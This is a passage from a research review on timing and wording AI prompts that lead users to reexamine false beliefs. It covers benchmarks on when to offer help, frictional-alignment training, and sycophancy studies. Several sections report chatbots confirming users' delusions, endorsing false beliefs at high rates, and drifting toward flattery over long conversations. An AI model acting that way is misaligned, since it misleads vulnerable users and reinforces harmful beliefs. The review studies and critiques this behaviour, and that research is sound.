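Knowing the outcome made little difference to how often people interrupted successful students. Some of their messages just praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a faulty step that happened not to matter. A rule that counts every interruption of a correct student as an error would penalize both kinds of message, although the second might be useful.

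The human teachers may have been patient because typing messages takes effort, rather than because they had better judgement, and about half had no teaching experience. Still, when the outcome was unknown, 5% of their messages revealed the full solution, compared with 14% of the models', and the models also gave near-complete solutions more often. In code debugging, the student did better when it had to answer immediately after the message than when it could reason further, probably because the message already contained the answer.

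One category of message, encouraging the student to check its own work, came close to a reassessment prompt. When the outcome was unknown, it accounted for two of the 111 messages that people sent and none of the 339 that models sent. Neither group used such prompts much when free to choose what to write, so a designer who wants a model to send them will have to ask for them explicitly or train the model to send them.

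A teacher shouldn't give away the answer if the student learns nothing from it. Teo and colleagues tested whether their student, a model, had learned anything by using 300 new problems that required the same skills. It did no better after seeing a record of the earlier help. This is weak evidence about people, because a model reading a record of its past work doesn't learn as a person would. In any case, the tenant needs the right answer about one bill more than practice at reading bills.

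### Predicting when people want help

The student in INT-BENCH was a model that did nothing except work on the problem. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 500 hours of real screen activity, mostly from university students, and identified the moments when participants turned to an AI tool. Language models received a record of the preceding five minutes and had to predict whether the person needed help at that point.

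Precision is the share of the system's offers of help that came at a moment of real need, and recall is the share of such moments when the system offered help. The reported figures imply that about half of the test moments were ones of need, so a system that always offered help would have scored about 50% for precision and 100% for recall.

| Model, without special prompting | Precision | Recall |
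|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 51.6% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 55.5% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 81.1% |

Most of these models were barely better than one that always offers help. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of them, offered help at 81% of the moments when it was needed, but also at about 52% of the moments when it wasn't. If help were needed at only one moment in ten, about 15% of its offers would be well timed. It might do better in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues chose the moments when help wasn't needed to resemble those when it was.

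Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. It made DeepSeek-V3.2 offer help more often, with almost no change in precision. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut recall from 94% to 17% and also lowered precision. Tang and colleagues observed that models using it tended to reason about hypothetical future problems instead of what the person needed now.

Training on real behaviour worked better than training on artificial examples. Llama-3.1-8B predicted 57.3% of moments correctly before training, 74.0% after training on 741 real examples, and 62.1% after training on the same number of artificial ones. The timing of the examples may partly explain the difference. The students used AI in bursts separated by long gaps, while a language model deciding at the same points whether to ask for help spread its requests much more evenly.

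A model could score perfectly on this test and still be bad at timing reassessment prompts. The students' behaviour shows when they wanted help, and people who are confidently wrong don't usually want any. The tenant asked an assistant whether the meter was faulty, but by the time she was 90% sure, she only wanted a letter.

Bodily signals have the same limitation. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered factual survey questions while a system tracked their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. When the system offered explanations at moments when people seemed to be struggling, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%. The comparison conditions offered help at random or deliberately mistimed moments, so the timing itself seems to have mattered. But the system looked for signs of strain, and someone who is comfortable with a false belief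 may show none.

### Leaving the timing to a separate program

An assistant can use one model to decide when to speak and another to talk to the user. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program much smaller than a language model to make that decision from a record of the files, applications and web pages a person had used. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event and calls a language model only when help seems warranted, indicating which files or pages matter.

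The researchers paired it with 14 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose for all 14 models, by 16.7 points on average, though GPT-5.4 gained only 3.1.

The results also show that models can be too hesitant as well as overeager. Left to decide for itself, the small Qwen3-8B had 99% recall and 15% precision, but recall was only 52% for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 71% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from a different test with different instructions, so they don't show that newer models would be more restrained on INT-BENCH. They do suggest that the right correction depends on the model, since an instruction to hold back could make a hesitant model worse.

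Better timing accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When the language models made a suggestion at every event, but still received the list of relevant files and pages, the average score was 3.2 points lower. Most events in the training data called for help, so constant suggestions were a reasonable strategy. False beliefs are presumably much rarer, so timing would matter more for them.

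### Friction while carrying out a task

A model that knows when to speak must still decide what to say. In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) list five kinds of "positive friction", meaning friction that has long-term benefits: revealing an assumption, pausing to reflect, repeating one's own words for emphasis, giving more detail than necessary, and asking a question.

They tested three of these with an assistant that made travel and restaurant bookings and with an agent that did household chores in a text-based simulation. GPT-4o-mini acted as the user in both.

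| Friction added | Bookings that met every request | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Revealing assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

Each kind of friction helped at least a little on its own. Combining them produced the best result for bookings but the worst for household tasks, probably because the agent used too many of its limited steps talking. Real users' limited patience could have a similar effect.

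For bookings, extra detail usually meant repeating all of the user's requirements when confirming. That would suit the tenant too. If the assistant began its reply with "You're comparing a bill for 61 days with a bill for 30", it would give her the crucial fact without asking her anything or claiming she was wrong.

The experiment tested whether friction helped a system find out what simulated users wanted. These users had fixed goals and never had to give up a false belief. Applying the friction labeling scheme to new conversations would also take some care. When trained students used it to label examples, even the pair who agreed most often reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

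### Training a model to ask about a conflict

Instructions and examples in a prompt leave the model itself unchanged. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained a model specifically to write remarks that make people reexamine their beliefs. Their method has two steps:

1. Given the conversation so far, *x*, the model describes a conflict between beliefs, *φ*. One person might believe something that another sees evidence against.
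2. Given both *x* and *φ*, the model writes a remark, *f*, that invites people to look at the evidence again. The remark doesn't have to say who is right.

For the tenant, *φ* might be "She thinks the meter is faulty because the bill doubled, but the bills cover different numbers of days", and *f* might be "How many days does each bill cover?" The first step is the harder one. The method was designed for groups, in which people voice their disagreements. The tenant and her assistant agree, so the model would have to find a conflict in the bills rather than in the conversation.

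The mathematical objective is a game between two players. One player, *D*, writes the description of the conflict, and the other, *Q*, writes the remark:

min over *D* of max over *Q* of E[*P*(*f* ≻ *φ* | *x*) − *β* KL(*Q*, *R*) + *β* KL(*D*, *R*)]

*P*(*f* ≻ *φ* | *x*) is the probability that an expert would prefer adding the remark to leaving the conflict as it is, and E is the average over conversations, descriptions and remarks. *Q* is trained to raise this probability. *D* is trained to lower it by finding conflicts that a glib remark won't resolve, which forces *Q* to write better ones. KL measures how far each player has moved from the reference model *R*, and *β* sets how heavily each is penalised for that distance. The KL terms have opposite signs because *Q* maximises the objective and *D* minimises it.

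In practice, Nath and colleagues don't train two players. They derive a formula that lets a single model learn from pairs of remarks, one better and one worse, about the same conflict in the same conversation:

loss = (1 − *β*(Δ + Δ′))²

Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better remark when its input includes the description of the conflict. Δ′ measures the same shift when the input is only the conversation. If the better remark has become twice as likely as under the reference model and the worse one half as likely, the shift is ln 2 − ln ½, or about 1.39. The loss reaches zero when the two shifts add up to 1/*β*, so training gives the model a definite preference for better remarks without pushing that preference to an extreme.

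The researchers needed thousands of such pairs, but human conversations contain few of them. One source was DeliData, a collection of conversations in which 500 small groups attempted a logic puzzle. Each group saw four cards and had to decide which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The groups made an average of 3.46 probing remarks each, or about 1,700 in all. In the other source, ten groups of three used a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The researchers found about four suitable remarks per group, or roughly 40 in almost three hours of recordings.

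GPT-4o therefore produced most of the training data. It described conflicts, wrote several possible remarks about each, and scored them out of 10. The researchers created more card-puzzle examples by swapping cards for equivalent ones, such as one even number for another. The final data had 68,618 pairs for the card puzzle and 56,698 for the weighing task. Two people compared remarks from 50 pairs per task, and agreed almost perfectly on the card puzzle and moderately well on the weighing task. So the preferences aren't arbitrary, but the model mostly learned which questions GPT-4o scores highly for two kinds of puzzle.

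To test the method, Nath and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama-3-8B with it and with three standard methods of learning from preferences (PPO, IPO and DPO). GPT-4o then compared each version's remarks with those of a baseline trained only to imitate good examples. The table shows how often each version won.

| Training method | Card puzzle | Weighing task, simulated conversations | Weighing task, real transcripts |
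|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.9% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| IPO | 70.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| DPO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| Frictional alignment | 75.7% | 91.5% | 90.9% |

The new method came first in every column, although its lead over DPO on the real transcripts is within the margin of error. The larger problem is that GPT-4o judged the remarks and had also written and scored the training data. A win therefore shows that the model learned to write remarks that GPT-4o rates highly, but not that those remarks would lead anyone to change a belief, let alone for the better.

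The study also didn't test timing, because the researchers chose the point at which each model had to write a remark. Nath and colleagues call the timing of interventions an open problem. As safeguards, they suggest either allowing a remark only when the task is at risk of failing or requiring a minimum number of utterances between remarks. The second option sets a fixed limit on frequency, which is as crude as MetaCues's clock.

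### What happened to simulated groups

A follow-up paper, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, September 2025), looked at whether the remarks improved groups' decisions. Several copies of GPT-4o-mini acted as group members and discussed the same two tasks, while a model trained by one of the methods made a remark on each of ten turns. The members responded freely in one setting, and in the other had instructions to acknowledge the remark but not act on its suggestions.

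| | Frictional alignment | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Card puzzle solved, members respond freely | 48.5% | 41.8% |
| Card puzzle solved, members resist | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| Weighing task, statements agreed on at the end, members respond freely | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Share of agreed statements that were wrong, members respond freely | 7.1% | 16.6% |
| Weighing task, statements agreed on at the end, members resist | 8.3 | 5.8 |
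| Share of agreed statements that were wrong, members resist | 7.8% | 8.4% |

In the free setting of the weighing task, groups with the DPO model agreed on more statements, but a larger share of those statements were wrong, so agreement shouldn't be treated as success. How often members changed their minds is no better as a measure. In the free setting of the card puzzle, members of groups with the PPO model changed their minds most often, but their answers improved least.

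Surprisingly, groups told not to act on the remarks did better with frictional alignment than groups free to follow them. The researchers suggest that the resisting members kept restating and refining the same points, which helped them agree. If so, some of the benefit came from the extra discussion, which a less carefully trained model might also have prompted.

Every group in the main comparisons had an intervening model, so the comparisons show which training method worked best but not whether the remarks helped. In the free card-puzzle groups, accuracy rose by 26.0 points between members' first answers and the end, compared with 24.4 points when the intervening model had only learned by imitation. People would also be less tolerant than GPT-4o-mini of an assistant that questioned them ten turns in a row.

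### Changing the assistant's own answers

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by stopping the assistant from confirming false beliefs in the first place, which doesn't require interrupting the user or deciding when to do so. The simplest way to try this is to give the model extra instructions without retraining it.

Even a large improvement could leave a problem. Suppose a model confirmed a delusion in 40 of 100 replies, and adding instructions reduced that to 10. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a 10% rate of sycophancy was enough to make spirals more common.

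A model that doubted everything would never confirm a delusion, so a fall in confirmations also doesn't show how the model handles true beliefs. Developers would need to test the same instructions on claims that sound strange but are true, such as a user's accurate report that her employer is monitoring her messages, and count how often the model wrongly casts doubt on them.

Instructions alone may not be enough. *Beacon* (Pandey, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which instructions did not remove sycophancy. Its benchmark has 420 prompts, each with two replies, and the model has to choose the better one. In one example, a manager asks whether to give a good review to a colleague who did poor work during a divorce. One reply praises the manager's empathy and recommends the good review. The other recommends an honest review and separate support. Tailored instructions reduced the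 more obvious sycophantic choices, but subtler ones persisted.

Instructions may work better against some errors than others. A delusion is usually a definite claim that a model can recognise and decline to confirm, but the manager's question contains no false statement to reject. The tenant's case is more like the manager's. "A rushed engineer is a reasonable cause for concern" isn't false, so an instruction not to confirm false beliefs might not have changed that reply. An instruction to compare the dates, quantities and units in any documents before explaining a difference between them would probably have changed it.

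Pandey and colleagues also tried activation steering, which alters a model's internal numerical state as it produces a reply. They identified patterns in that state associated with sycophancy and pushed the model away from them. This requires access to the model's internals, so the model's developer can do it but a company that rents the model through an online service cannot.

An instruction can also depend on a detector's output. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an intervention that gives the model a score for how delusional the user's latest post appears and tells it to respond accordingly. This separates detection from response, as the small timing program does for offers of help. But a wrong score could make the model treat a healthy user as unwell, which was one of Fitzgerald's complaints about Claude's long-conversation reminder.

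### Keeping it up over a long conversation

An instruction that works in the first reply may have less influence by the fiftieth. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) examines how this could happen, using 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who is open-minded, curious and suggestible. At each turn, the models also had to state their assumptions about the user. In every model, the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, company or a sense of belonging grew steadily. So did the assumption that the user knew more than the model did.

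The last of these could matter most for reassessment prompts. As a model comes to treat the tenant as the better informed party, it has less reason to question her, even though she has added only that the engineer was rushed and a neighbour complained. However, the assumptions a model states may not be the ones that drive its replies, and a suggestible simulated user does little to challenge it.

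*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from real conversations. It analyses what appear to be largely the same logs of harmed users that Moore's team studied. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. This mutual influence resembles the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated. The logs are observational, so the better fit doesn't prove that the chatbots' messages caused the users' later ones.

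If models drift in this way, the model that has been talking to the user is a poor choice for writing a prompt late in the conversation. Anthropic's tests support this concern, since its 2025 models rarely corrected course when they continued older conversations that might have been sycophantic. A developer could instead give a fresh copy of the model the tenant's bills and her conclusion, without the dozen messages in between, and ask whether the documents support it. The copy would not have already agreed with her about the engineer, but it could miss something relevant that she mentioned only in the chat, so the developer would have to measure both kinds of error.

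Drift also varies by model. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes tests by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more cautious. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that in 20-turn conversations in the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

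That study also compared the chat interface with the API, which programs use to send text directly to a model. It found large differences between the two, but it covered only 56 conversations. INT-BENCH and ProAgentBench both used APIs, as automated tests usually do. A developer who measures how often and when a model prompts users should therefore repeat the measurement in the finished app, and well into long conversations.
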